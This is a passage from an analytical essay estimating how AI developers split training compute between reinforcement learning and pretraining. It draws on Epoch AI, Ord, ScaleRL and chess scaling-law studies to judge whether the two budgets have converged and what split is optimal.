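Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, similarly wrote in a January 2025 essay that Epoch AI quotes that every company was still spending little on RL. He said that going from $100,000 to $1 million was enough for huge gains, and that companies were already working to raise the amount to hundreds of millions and billions. It isn't clear whether his dollar figures refer to actual models. In June 2025, Patel and AJ still described RL spending as generally small next to pretraining.

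OpenAI's main public clue about its RL compute is a chart from its presentation of o3, the successor to its first reasoning model, o1. The chart plots scores on the AIME maths exam against training compute, and shows that the final version of o3 used ten times as much compute as o1. The presenters didn't say whether they meant RL compute or total training compute. Epoch AI argues that it is almost certainly RL alone, because the earliest version of o1 on the chart already scores about 25% with a ten-thousandth of o3's compute, and a model with so little training in total could hardly have solved any AIME problems. The argument is convincing, but the chart then only compares RL runs with each other, so it doesn't show how large they were relative to pretraining.

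### The convergence forecast

OpenAI released o3 about four months after o1. In May 2025, Epoch AI used the jump between the two models to forecast when RL compute would catch up with the total compute of the largest training runs. If RL compute was near R1's level at the time and kept growing tenfold every three to five months, it would probably catch up by 2026. After that, it could grow only as fast as total training compute, which was rising about fourfold a year.

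If RL compute grows tenfold every four months, it grows by a factor of 1,000 a year. Frontier training compute grows fourfold a year, so the gap between them shrinks by a factor of 250 a year. Epoch AI put R1's RL at 6 × 10²³ FLOP and the frontier at just over 10²⁶, a roughly 170-fold gap that would close in 11 months. DeepSeek's published settings imply only 10²² FLOP for R1-Zero. At that level the gap is 10,000-fold and would take 20 months to close. A starting point 60 times lower therefore delays convergence by only nine months, from the spring of 2026 to about January 2027.

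The same error weakens the evidence that RL compute was already close behind pretraining compute. Epoch AI cited R1 and Llama-Nemotron Ultra as models that used more than 10²³ FLOP of RL. R1 used far less, and Llama-Nemotron Ultra exceeds that figure only if Nvidia's chips averaged about 30% of their peak speed. If they averaged 3%, as in R1-Zero's training, Llama-Nemotron Ultra's RL would have used 1.5 × 10²² FLOP.

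### Claims of parity

The first claim that RL compute had caught up with pretraining came two months after the forecast. xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) states that the company used its cluster of 200,000 GPUs to run RL "at pretraining scale", with over ten times as much compute as before. The announcement doesn't give FLOP or GPU-hours, so "pretraining scale" could mean that RL used as much total compute as pretraining, or that it ran on as many chips for a shorter time.

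According to Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, the tenfold increase in RL compute is relative to Grok 3. If Grok 4's RL equalled its pretraining, and both models had the same amount of pretraining, Grok 3's RL was about 10% of pretraining, and total compute rose 1.8-fold. But R&D World reported that Elon Musk spoke at the launch of a tenfold increase in training from Grok 2 to Grok 3 and another from Grok 3 to Grok 4. Palazzolo's and Musk's figures can both be true only if Grok 4 also had much more pretraining, or if RL already dominated Grok 3. Musk may have been speaking loosely. R&D World also reports that xAI's co-founder Jimmy Ba claimed the company used ten times more RL compute than any rival. Outsiders can't check this because the rivals don't publish their figures.

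Epoch AI estimated that RL for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, took between 10% and 200% as much compute as pretraining. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training (RL and the other stages after pretraining) until late 2024. RL's share probably rose after that because new reasoning methods made it possible to get the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute.

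Epoch AI illustrates this with a model that takes $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training. With the new methods, $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training would be enough. Post-training therefore rises from 1% to 10% of pretraining spending, so a higher ratio can come from a smaller model as well as from more RL. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI chose a smaller model partly because it lacked the time, the computing power for experiments and the training data to do this much post-training on a model the size of GPT-4.5.

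DeepSeek also expanded its post-training. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports a post-training budget of more than 10% of the pretraining cost. If that cost refers to the 2.66 million GPU-hours used to pretrain the original V3, post-training took at least 266,000 GPU-hours, compared with 147,000 for all of R1. DeepSeek generated 85,000 prompts in more than 1,800 simulated environments to teach the model to use tools. The company believes a lack of post-training compute is one of the main reasons open models trail closed ones on hard tasks.

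In the clearest claim, Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* states that the company scaled RL up 20-fold from the model's predecessor, using the same base model, and that post-training used more compute than the base model's pretraining. If nearly all of that post-training compute went to RL, the predecessor's RL used at least about 5% as much compute as pretraining.

| Date | Model | RL relative to pretraining | Unit | Basis |
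|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | 0.2% (all post-training) | GPU-hours | Developer's figures |
| Spring 2025 | Llama-Nemotron Ultra | 0.4% | FLOP | Epoch AI, from GPU-hours |
| Spring 2025 | Phi-4-reasoning | Under 0.01% | FLOP | Epoch AI, from steps and a chart |
| April 2025 | o3 | Unknown, but ten times o1's RL | Compute, no unit | OpenAI's chart |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | About 100%, if the claim means total compute | Compute, no unit | Developer's statement |
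| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 10% to 200% | FLOP | Epoch AI's estimate |
| December 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Over 10% (all post-training) | Cost | Developer's statement |
| Early 2026 | Composer 1.5 | Over 100% (all post-training) | Compute, no unit | Developer's statement |
| May 2026 | Composer 2.5 | About 570% (with added pretraining) | Compute, no unit | Developer's graphic |

Shares of cost and shares of FLOP differ because RL uses chips less efficiently than pretraining, though Epoch AI is unsure how much less. The main text of *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) gives utilisation ranges that make RL about half as efficient as pretraining. Its appendix gives a range of only 1% to 10% for RL, which makes it about a seventh as efficient. V3.2's 10% of cost might therefore be only 1.5% to 5% in FLOP.

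### Someone else's base model

Cursor built Composer 1.5 on an existing base model and compared its own spending with the cost of pretraining that model. A company that starts from someone else's model has good reason to spend most of its compute on RL, because the pretraining is already paid for. A developer that pays for both stages has to divide its budget between them.

The base models can also be small by frontier standards. Composer 2.5, which Cursor released in May 2026, is built on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *Composer 2.5 hits near-frontier at 60 lower spend* (Creeta) reports that Cursor's launch graphic attributes about 85% of the total compute to Cursor's own additional training and RL, and *Model Drop* (2026) gives the same figure. If so, Cursor used about 5.7 times as much compute as Moonshot did.

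Cursor's 85% share is less impressive in absolute terms. *How to update if pre-training is dead* puts the pretraining of Kimi K2, which K2.5 descends from, at about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If that were the other 15% of the compute, the total would be 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and Cursor's part would be 1.7 × 10²⁵, or about 3% of the frontier budget of 6 × 10²⁶. Any further training by Moonshot between K2 and K2.5 would raise both the total and Cursor's part. Cursor's 85% also includes extra pretraining, so RL alone accounts for less.

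The ratio of RL to pretraining is hard to define for Cognition, another coding company. *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) describes a model that Cognition trained with RL from Kimi K3, Moonshot's flagship of July 2026. Moonshot had already given K3 extensive RL for programming, and Cognition's RL raised many benchmark scores by another five or six points. Dividing Cognition's RL compute by K3's pretraining compute would leave out Moonshot's RL, but adding Moonshot's RL to the denominator would count it as pretraining.

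SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. If so, OpenAI pretrained that model once and ran RL on it several times. The RL runs could together be larger than the pretraining run even if each was smaller.

### Distillation and synthetic data

Developers can save compute by training one model on another model's output, a method called distillation. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* lists 2.664 million GPU-hours for pretraining and 5,000 for post-training, a ratio of 0.2%. But DeepSeek also transferred reasoning ability to V3 from a model in the R1 series, and 5,000 hours is far too little to include that model's RL. Distillation also helps explain the low ratios for Llama-Nemotron Ultra and Phi-4-reasoning, which both benefited from other companies' RL. Nvidia trained its model on text from DeepSeek-R1,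 and Microsoft used text from OpenAI's o3-mini.

In 2026, developers used distillation for part of what they had previously done with RL. In Lambert's account, developers in 2022 and 2023 usually trained the model on human examples, trained a reward model on human preferences, and then ran RL against the reward model. R1 made large-scale RL the central stage. Developers now train many specialist models and merge their abilities into a single model. Lambert lists DeepSeek V4, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and the latest GPT models among those that use this approach.

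*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how DeepSeek turns one pretrained model into separate specialists for areas such as maths, programming and following instructions. DeepSeek trains each specialist first on examples and then with GRPO, a reinforcement learning (RL) algorithm. It also trains different specialists to reason at different lengths. In the last stage, called on-policy distillation, a single student model writes its own answers and is trained to bring its next-token probabilities closer to those of the relevant specialist. More than ten specialists act as teachers. This stage entirely replaces the RL stage in which V3.2 learned all its subjects together.

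Whether the last stage counts as RL could change the ratio considerably. It resembles RL because the model learns from its own rollouts, but the feedback comes from a teacher at every token instead of from a grader at the end. It also uses similar compute, since a teacher of the same size as the model adds one forward pass, as the reference model does in GRPO, and the total is again 10 operations per parameter for each token.

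The specialists also complicate the conversion to human years. If a developer uses the same maths problem to train two specialists and again during distillation, the compute for all three goes into the total, but the problem adds to the task-time only once, so FLOP per human-year rises even if group size and the number of epochs are the same in every run.

Synthetic data also makes it harder to separate RL compute from pretraining compute. Epoch AI asks whether a small model's training compute should include the compute for a larger model that wrote some of its training text. If a developer runs RL on a large model and puts its solutions into the pretraining data for the next one, one could reasonably count that RL compute under either stage. The text may also come from a competitor's model. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax, a Chinese developer, extracted more than 13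 million exchanges from Claude for distillation.

### Final runs and research

The ratios in the table cover only the training of particular models. Developers spend most of their research compute on other things, such as trying out ideas at small scale, generating data and training models they never release.

Denain and Wu estimate how much of developers' spending goes to the final training runs behind released models. For OpenAI in 2024, it was 9.6% of about $5 billion in research and development compute. They could make the same calculation for the Chinese rivals MiniMax and Z.ai because both disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026. Final runs took 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million. These estimates are rough. About 40% of MiniMax's final-run total comes from one video model, whose estimated cost ranges from $5 million to $51 million.

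RL may need more of this experimentation than pretraining does. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a fully open model, describes about nine days of post-training, during which the developers ran each stage several times with different settings. They explain that the theory of RL is less developed, so they had to find good settings by trial and error. Pretraining still took most of their GPU-hours.

Lambert cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that post-training takes 55% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined compute in late 2026 and pretraining takes 7%. These company-wide shares don't show how compute was split in training a released model. Suppose a company spends $100 million on a final pretraining run and $100 million on experiments for it, then $100 million on a final RL run and $700 million on RL experiments. Overall, it spends four times as much on RL as on pretraining, but it spends the same amount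 on each of the two runs that produce the released model.

RL also has costs that pretraining mostly avoids. Lambert mentions language models that grade answers, the memory that long rollouts take up, and the monitoring of models' reasoning. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the inference compute being monitored. None of this spending adds tasks or rollouts, so converting the whole RL budget into years of human work gives too high a figure.

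### Whether the budgets converged

The forecast was broadly right about spending at the largest companies. The SemiAnalysis figures imply nearly eight times as much spending on post-training as on pretraining by late 2026. Less could still be spent on RL than on pretraining in the final runs, but only if the share of the RL budget that goes to final runs is less than about an eighth of the corresponding share of the pretraining budget.

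The case for convergence is weaker in FLOP. If RL is half as efficient as pretraining, the ratio of RL to pretraining falls from eight to about four, and if it is a seventh as efficient, the two stages are about equal. Allowing for experiments could then put RL below pretraining in the released models. xAI claimed parity for a particular frontier model but didn't give a unit. Convergence in FLOP is therefore plausible but unproven, and one pair of figures from OpenAI or Anthropic would resolve much of the uncertainty.

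Open developers had probably not converged by the end of 2025, when DeepSeek was at little more than 10% even by cost. For 2026, there is a hint in the size of Moonshot's RL. *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a model with 104 billion active parameters and RL across general, agentic and coding tasks. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* adds that the agentic RL ran in 51 million sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. If each sandbox held one rollout of 100,000 tokens, the average that Erdil and colleagues reported for new RL tasks in 2025, the total would be

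51 million × 100,000 × 104 billion × 8 ≈ 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

If Moonshot pretrained K3 on 33 trillion tokens, as many as DeepSeek used for V4, reinforcement learning would have used about 20% as much compute as pretraining. With rollouts of a million tokens, it would have used twice as much as pretraining. The token count and the rollout length are both guesses, but they suggest that a leading open model could now use either less or more compute for reinforcement learning than for pretraining.

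### The size of a frontier pretraining run

Barnett and colleagues' frontier budget of 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP is far above what DeepSeek uses. Its largest V4 model has 49 billion active parameters and learned from 33 trillion tokens:

6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is three times V3's pretraining and about a sixtieth of the frontier budget.

GPT-4.5, from early 2025, is the best-studied case among closed models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, which gives 1.1 to 4.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 35% utilisation. *How to update if pre-training is dead* estimates that it used 100 to 200 times as much compute as Kimi K2, or 3 to 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The 6 × 10²⁶ figure that Barnett and colleagues used was therefore at the top of the plausible range at the time. The later GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5.

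A shortage of chips helps explain why budgets stopped growing. Transformer quotes an estimate by Epoch AI's Josh You that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take at least 200,000 GPUs, and probably more. OpenAI had about 500,000 at the start of 2025 and would have had to use around half of them for three months, leaving too few for experiments and for serving customers.

That constraint has since loosened. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. If 7% went to pretraining, the share SemiAnalysis estimates for the end of the year, the pretraining budget would be $3.5 billion. At V3's cost per operation, that would pay for about 2.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and newer chips should do more for the same money. The budget would have to cover a year of experiments and possibly several models, but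 a single run of 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take only about a quarter of it.

SpaceXAI, which now includes xAI, has the hardware for larger runs, with a cluster equivalent to a million H100s. At 35% utilisation, the whole cluster would perform about 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days. Cursor is training a new model from scratch with SpaceXAI, but that run is probably much smaller. Cursor says it uses ten times more total compute, which would be around 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP if the comparison is with Composer 2.5.

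Developers may also choose to use less compute for pretraining because the methods are improving. The coding start-up Magic reports in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it matched the base model of DeepSeek's V4-Pro at predicting unseen text, using about a fiftieth of the FLOP. With that method, the same RL run would be about 50 times larger relative to pretraining.

The figure of 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP is therefore still reasonable for a frontier pretraining run, although the true number for any current flagship model could be anywhere from about 10²⁶ to 3 × 10²⁷. At a fixed conversion rate from FLOP to human years, that range alone means the total could be anywhere from a sixth of the original estimate to five times that estimate.

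## Whether reinforcement learning should match pretraining

xAI and Cursor say their RL budgets have reached the size of a pretraining budget, but equal spending doesn't necessarily produce the best model. With the same total, a developer might do better by spending a third as much on RL as on pretraining, or three times as much. Barnett and colleagues' estimate depends on this, because they assume that the two budgets will match. At the same exchange rate, an RL budget a third the size would cover about 3,300 human years instead of 10,000.

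### Why equal spending became a benchmark

A developer can increase RL cheaply while it is still a small part of the bill. Suppose pretraining costs $100 million and the developer decides to do ten times as much RL as before:

| RL relative to pretraining | Total cost before | Total cost after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $101 million | $110 million | 1.09 times |
| 10% | $110 million | $200 million | 1.8 times |
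| 100% | $200 million | $1.1 billion | 5.5 times |
| 1,000% | $1.1 billion | $10.1 billion | 9.2 times |

When RL uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL raises total training compute by about 9%. If the two start out equal, the same increase multiplies the total by 5.5, and further increases in RL raise the total almost proportionally.

Toby Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, uses the same arithmetic to argue that OpenAI got its early gains from RL while adding little to its total training compute. Once RL uses roughly as much compute as pretraining, scaling it further increases the total substantially.

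The best way to divide a budget depends on what each stage adds to the model. Suppose performance rises by a for every tenfold increase in pretraining compute P, and by b for every tenfold increase in RL compute R:

performance = constant + a × log₁₀ P + b × log₁₀ R

If P + R is fixed, performance is highest when moving a little compute from one stage to the other makes no difference. This happens when a/P = b/R, or

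R / P = b / a

Equal spending is best only if a tenfold increase in RL helps exactly as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining. If it helps half as much, the developer should spend half as much on RL as on pretraining.

Making RL less efficient by a constant factor doesn't change this ratio. If RL needed a thousand times as much compute as it does now to reach each level of performance, the formula's value would fall by 3b however the developer split the budget, so the best split would stay the same. The ratio changes only if that factor grows or shrinks as the budget increases. The formula is an approximation and fails when performance nears a ceiling, but it helps in judging arguments about how inefficient RL is.

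### Bits of information per FLOP

Ord makes one such argument in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). He compares how many bits of information pretraining and reinforcement learning give the model. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

In pretraining, the model learns what the next token is. Picking one token out of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits. Some tokens are much more common than others, so a model that knows their frequencies has only about 11 bits left to learn from each. The preceding text makes the next token even more predictable, and Ord estimates that about 3 bits per token remain for most of pretraining.

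He checks this figure against GPT-4, which he takes to have about 10¹² parameters and 10¹³ training tokens. At 32 bits per parameter, the model could store about 3 bits per training token. This check is weak support, because the amount a model can store isn't the amount it learned, and at 8 bits per parameter the result would be less than 1 bit per token.

In RL with pass-or-fail scoring, the model learns at most one bit per rollout, however long the rollout is. It gets the full bit only when it has an even chance of success. If it succeeds with probability p, the average is

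−p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂ (1 − p)

At a success rate of 25%, a pass-or-fail result provides an average of 0.81 bits of information. At 2%, the lowest rate that some of Barber and Denain's interviewees would accept, it provides 0.14 bits, because the model almost always fails and learns little from another failure.

Ord's most extreme example is a rollout of a million tokens. METR allowed o3 about 16 million tokens per task, including the text it read, and the model succeeded about half the time on tasks that take people an hour and a half. Ord guesses that about a million of those tokens were output. If a developer used such tasks for RL, each rollout would provide at most one bit, while a million tokens of pretraining text would provide about 3 million. For a model with R1's 37 billion active parameters, the compute per bit would be:

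- Pretraining: 6 × 37 billion / 3 ≈ 7.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP
- RL: 8 × 37 billion × 1 million ≈ 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

RL would need about 4 million times as much compute per bit as pretraining, even without counting attention. With rollouts of 10,000 tokens, closer to the length early reasoning models produced, the ratio would be about 40,000.

### Whether the bits are useful

DeepSeek's run shows the problem with using bits to measure what a model gains. R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts provided at most 5.3 million bits, or about 0.7 megabytes. At 3 bits per token, V3's pretraining provided 5.5 terabytes, about 8 million times as much. Yet the RL run turned V3 into a model that could work through long maths problems.

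Ord acknowledges that his figures are upper limits and that some information is worth much more than other information. Whether a solution works is nearly always relevant to the task, while the exact wording of a hasty online comment is worth very little. A random digit carries about 3.3 bits, slightly more than Ord's estimate for a token of ordinary text, but teaches a model almost nothing.

The blog post *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) develops this objection. Its author at first agreed with Ord's reasoning, but was puzzled that RL can noticeably improve a model in as few as ten steps. The post argues that RL provides far fewer bits than pretraining, but all of them help the model succeed at the task, whereas most of the bits from pretraining help it predict words that have no effect on whether it succeeds.

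To support this, the post compares RL with training a model to reproduce its own successful rollouts token by token. Like pretraining, this method provides a signal at every token, so it should beat RL if bits per FLOP were what mattered. The post says it does worse, but gives no measurements and calls itself speculative. DeepSeek's V4 is partial evidence the other way, since token-by-token distillation replaced its final RL stage, but the teacher models had themselves learned from RL.

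The small number of bits still limits what RL can do. The same post argues that RL works only when the model is already close to the desired behaviour, and that RL couldn't teach language to an untrained model. This would explain why developers often train a model on examples of similar work before starting RL, so that at least some of its rollouts succeed.

Developers can also get more than one bit from a rollout. *LLM-as-a-Coach* (2026) calculates that a score from 1 to 10 carries at most 3.3 bits, and that 1,024 tokens of written feedback could carry up to 17,600. The second figure assumes that every token is equally likely, so random text would count for as much as good advice of the same length. At Ord's 3 bits per token, the feedback would carry about 3,000 bits, only some of which would help.

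Ord suggests that RL's inefficiency limits how broadly models improve. Pretraining covers every subject people write about, so a model that improves at one thing usually improves at many others. He expects RL to make models very good at the tasks they train on but to improve them less at everything else. He points to DeepMind's early game-playing systems, where RL on one Atari game usually made it harder to learn another. Those systems had no pretraining, so they may be a poor guide to language models. If he is right, though, developers need RL tasks from every field they want a model to be good at, and the supply of tasks matters even more than Barnett and colleagues suggest.

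### OpenAI's training curves

A more direct way to compare the stages is to see how much performance improves when each gets more compute. OpenAI published two charts of o1's scores on the AIME maths exam. One shows how scores change with more RL compute, and the other with more inference compute, which lets the finished model think for longer. Each chart covers roughly a hundredfold increase in compute.

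By Ord's reading, a hundred times as much inference raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while a hundred times as much RL raised it only from about 33% to 66%. He concludes that going from 20% to 80% through RL alone would take about 10,000 times as much compute. The o3 chart is similar, with scores rising from about 26% to 88% over a ten-thousandfold increase in RL. Calculating directly from his percentages gives 4,000 times for the first chart and 7,000 for the o3 chart, which is reasonably close to 10,000 for numbers read off a graph.

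Ord compares RL with pretraining using two older estimates that a hundredfold increase in training compute is worth about a thousandfold increase in inference. By his rule, matching that gain takes a millionfold increase in RL. A hundredfold increase in pretraining is about the size of the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. He estimates that developers had already increased RL about a millionfold by November 2025 while at most doubling their total training cost. Another millionfold increase would multiply the total by about a million. He expected room for one or two more tenfold increases in RL before further growth became expensive.

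Ord's figures imply a best split between the stages, though he doesn't calculate it. The millionfold increase in RL is six tenfold steps and the hundredfold increase in pretraining is two, so each step of RL is worth a third as much as a step of pretraining. That makes b/a 1/3 in the formula above, so a developer should spend a third as much on RL as on pretraining, or 25% of the total.

Missing this target by a moderate amount would require little extra compute. Under the same assumptions, a developer who split compute equally between the two stages would need about 14% more in total to get the same performance, and one who used a tenth as much for RL as for pretraining would need about 11% more. The increase is much larger at the extremes. The developer would need 1.8 times as much compute with RL at 1% of pretraining, and 3.5 times as much with RL at ten times pretraining.

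These results depend on Ord's reading of a few charts, and Epoch AI questions that reading in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). OpenAI's original charts have few data points and no numbers on the compute axis, and outsiders don't know the details of the training. Epoch AI also thinks RL methods have probably improved since o1 and o3. OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while it was a tiny part of the cost, and much of the later effort went into applying it to new subjects. If better methods doubled the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute, the best RL budget would rise from a third of the pretraining budget to two-thirds.

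Epoch AI agrees that giving a model more time to think often takes less compute than more RL, when the model can already do the task that way. But RL can also teach a model to do tasks it couldn't do before with any amount of thinking. A comparison based on one maths exam doesn't measure the value of those new abilities.

Ord sees the shallow curves as consistent with RL's low information per FLOP. But a constant shortage of information would raise the compute needed for every level of performance by the same factor, leaving the slope unchanged. For the curve to flatten, RL has to become less efficient as training goes on, which could happen if rollouts get longer. If their average length grows in proportion to the number of steps, total compute grows with the square of the number of steps, so a hundred times as much compute allows only ten times as many steps. Each tenfold increase in compute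 would then bring half the improvement it would with rollouts of constant length. R1-Zero's responses grew much longer during training, but OpenAI hasn't published the equivalent data for o1 or o3.

### ScaleRL and the limits of a single model

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) provides much better data on how RL improves with compute. The researchers used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia GB200 chips, mostly to compare training methods on a model with 8 billion parameters. They combined the best methods into a recipe called ScaleRL and used it for one run of 100,000 GPU-hours, about as many as DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, but on much faster chips.

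The model trained on a set of about 53,000 maths problems, apart from 1,000 that the researchers held back for testing. Every 100 steps, it made 16 attempts at each test problem. The average pass rate followed an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the pass rate after C GPU-hours, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the pass rate the model would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the gain from R₀ to A, and B controls how steeply the curve rises.

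For the longest run, the researchers fitted the S-shaped curve to the data up to 50,000 GPU-hours and used it to predict the rest. The prediction closely matched the results, with a ceiling of 64.5%. A power law, which researchers normally use for pretraining, gave a ceiling of 100% when fitted to the same data. When they left out the first 5,000 GPU-hours instead of the first 1,500, the power law gave 74%, while the S-shaped curve still gave 64.5%.

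The test was easier than the size of the run suggests, because the model improved little in the second half. With the published values, a C_mid of about 10,900 hours and a B of 1.7, the model had made 93% of its possible gain by 50,000 hours and 98% by 100,000. Khatri and colleagues also predicted a larger model's results at 45,000 hours from its first 16,000. That test was somewhat harder because the model still had about a tenth of its gain to make.

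In three repeats of a smaller version of the run, the ceiling varied by no more than 1.5 percentage points. Changes to the method could move it much further. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61% in one comparison. Allowing longer answers raised it from 61% to 64.5%, but the run then needed more than four times as much compute to make half of its total gain. A developer who compared the two answer lengths only in short runs would have chosen the one with the lower ceiling. These results support Epoch AI's point that the early OpenAI charts may not reflect what better methods can do.

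Changing the number of attempts per problem from 8 to 32 while keeping the total batch the same made little difference, although *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) finds that the best number increases with the compute budget before levelling off.

The curve applies to one model and one set of problems. Khatri and colleagues increased compute by going through the same problems again, so the task-time stayed the same. At five minutes per problem, 52,000 problems are about half a year of human work. Once the model is near its ceiling, more compute on the same problems improves it almost not at all, and a developer who raised RL compute to the level of pretraining by repeating problems would waste most of the money.

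A stronger starting model can raise the ceiling. The larger model, Llama 4 Scout (17 billion active parameters), had a ceiling of 71% and overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the RL compute. This comparison leaves out the compute needed to pretrain the larger model, so we can't use it to decide how to divide a budget between pretraining and RL.

### Chess models trained from scratch

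Studying the split directly requires varying both stages, which would be extremely expensive with large language models. Shen and colleagues did this with small chess models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters. They pretrained the models on moves from human games, trained them on examples of reasoning written as possible continuations of a game, and then used RL on chess puzzles. A model scored 1 if it found every move of the solution and 0 otherwise.

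They ran RL from 36 pretrained checkpoints of four sizes, from 20 million to 680 million parameters. They stopped most runs well before the ceiling, where a short section of the S-shaped curve is nearly straight on a logarithmic scale. This gave them a law that covers both stages:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C_RL − 20)

R is the share of puzzles the model solves in a single attempt, and C_RL is the RL compute in FLOP. L is the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts moves in games it hasn't seen. N is the number of parameters and T is the number of pretraining tokens.

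The term f(L) is the score after 10²⁰ FLOP of RL, because the second term is then zero. A lower pretraining loss almost always meant a higher score at that point. The factor g, the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute, was larger for models that had trained on more games and slightly larger for bigger models. Pretraining therefore raises the score at 10²⁰ FLOP and makes later RL more effective.

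Shen and colleagues then used the law to search for the best split of compute between pretraining and RL, trying about 400 splits for each model size with budgets between 10¹⁷ and 10²¹ FLOP. The best share for RL rose from about 20% of total compute for a 50-million-parameter model to 28% for a 680-million-parameter model. Ignoring the brief stage in between, RL would use 25% to 39% as much compute as pretraining. Their actual runs followed the same trend. For the 20-million-parameter model, RL's share of compute in the best runs rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew.

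Ord's figures imply a ratio of 33%, which is within this range. This is probably a coincidence, since his figures come from a maths exam and estimates about much larger models. Shen and colleagues also found that performance changes little near the best split, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the upward trend.

The case for RL was weaker when a model could try each puzzle 16 times and needed only one success than when it had a single attempt. RL still improved the smallest model, but it barely changed the larger ones and sometimes made them slightly worse. More pretraining often helped more than RL.

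For example, suppose a model solves each of two puzzles 10% of the time. After RL, it solves one of them 60% of the time and never solves the other. Its average success rate with one attempt rises from 10% to 30%. With 16 attempts, it had an 81% chance of solving each puzzle before RL. After RL, it almost always solves one and never solves the other, so its average falls to 50%.

Shen and colleagues found that on easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already tended to make. On hard puzzles, it sometimes brought out correct moves that the model had rarely made, but it also made some wrong moves more likely. A developer may therefore want to spend less on RL if its users can check answers and try again, for example by running a program's tests, than if they need the first answer to be right.

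The researchers repeated part of the experiment on maths, using a 1-billion-parameter language model. They took 14 checkpoints trained on 10 billion to 200 billion tokens of text, much of it mathematical, and ran RL on about 25,000 maths problems. Again, models with a lower pretraining loss scored higher after RL, and those trained on more text improved faster. This suggests that the relationship isn't unique to chess. But the researchers used only one model size and didn't look for the best split, so this experiment doesn't confirm the range of 20% to 28%.

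### Why the law can't set a frontier budget

The best RL share rose by about 7 percentage points for each tenfold increase in model size, but there are good reasons not to believe an extrapolation of this trend to frontier models. Extending it from 680 million parameters to 500 billion, a plausible size for a frontier model, would give an RL share of about 48%, or almost equal spending on RL and pretraining.

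Barnett and colleagues' frontier budget of 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP is 600,000 times the largest budget in the search. The law was already less accurate at the top of the range that Shen and colleagues tested. When they predicted the runs of each model size from those of the other sizes, the typical error was 1.3 to 1.7 percentage points for the three smaller sizes and 4.8 points for the largest.

The law also has no ceiling on the gains from RL, because it adds the same amount for every tenfold increase in compute. Khatri and colleagues found that the gains eventually shrink to almost nothing on a fixed set of problems. A developer can raise the ceiling with new tasks or a better model, but the law doesn't include the number or variety of tasks.

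Chess also differs from language in ways that could change the best split. The chess models use only 81 different tokens, and every puzzle has one correct solution that a program can check. The models also exhaust the useful information in their training data faster. Doubling the number of games cuts the part of the loss that depends on data by about 38%, while doubling the text for a language model cuts it by about 18%. The benefits of pretraining on more data probably last longer in language, which would favour using more of the compute for pretraining while new text is available.

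Theory doesn't guarantee that the best share for RL keeps rising, either. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (Patel, Confavreux and colleagues, 2026) studies a simple system that makes a series of yes-or-no decisions and gets a reward only if all of them are right. With six decisions, random guessing succeeds on average once in 64 attempts, so RL starts slowly and speeds up as the system improves. In this model, the best share for RL can rise and then fall as the budget grows. It also depends on the worked examples used before RL, because RL is more worthwhile when they contain more errors. The system is far too simple to predict the right share for a language model, but it shows that a trend over one range of budgets can reverse in another.

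Developers may also stop treating pretraining and RL as separate stages. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) compares the usual sequence of stages with a unified method that can mix ordinary training text into the RL updates. With the same total compute, including pretraining, the unified method was more accurate at small and large budgets, while the usual sequence was sometimes better at intermediate ones. If developers adopt such methods, some of what they now count as pretraining will happen during RL, and the ratio of RL to pretraining compute will depend on how they label that training.

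## How wide the error is

DeepSeek has published enough about R1-Zero for outsiders to calculate its exchange rate, and the estimate for a model of that size still runs from 3,700 to 119,000 years, depending on how they count tasks and compute. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish these settings for their current models. A forecaster who wants a figure for a frontier run therefore has to guess most of this formula:

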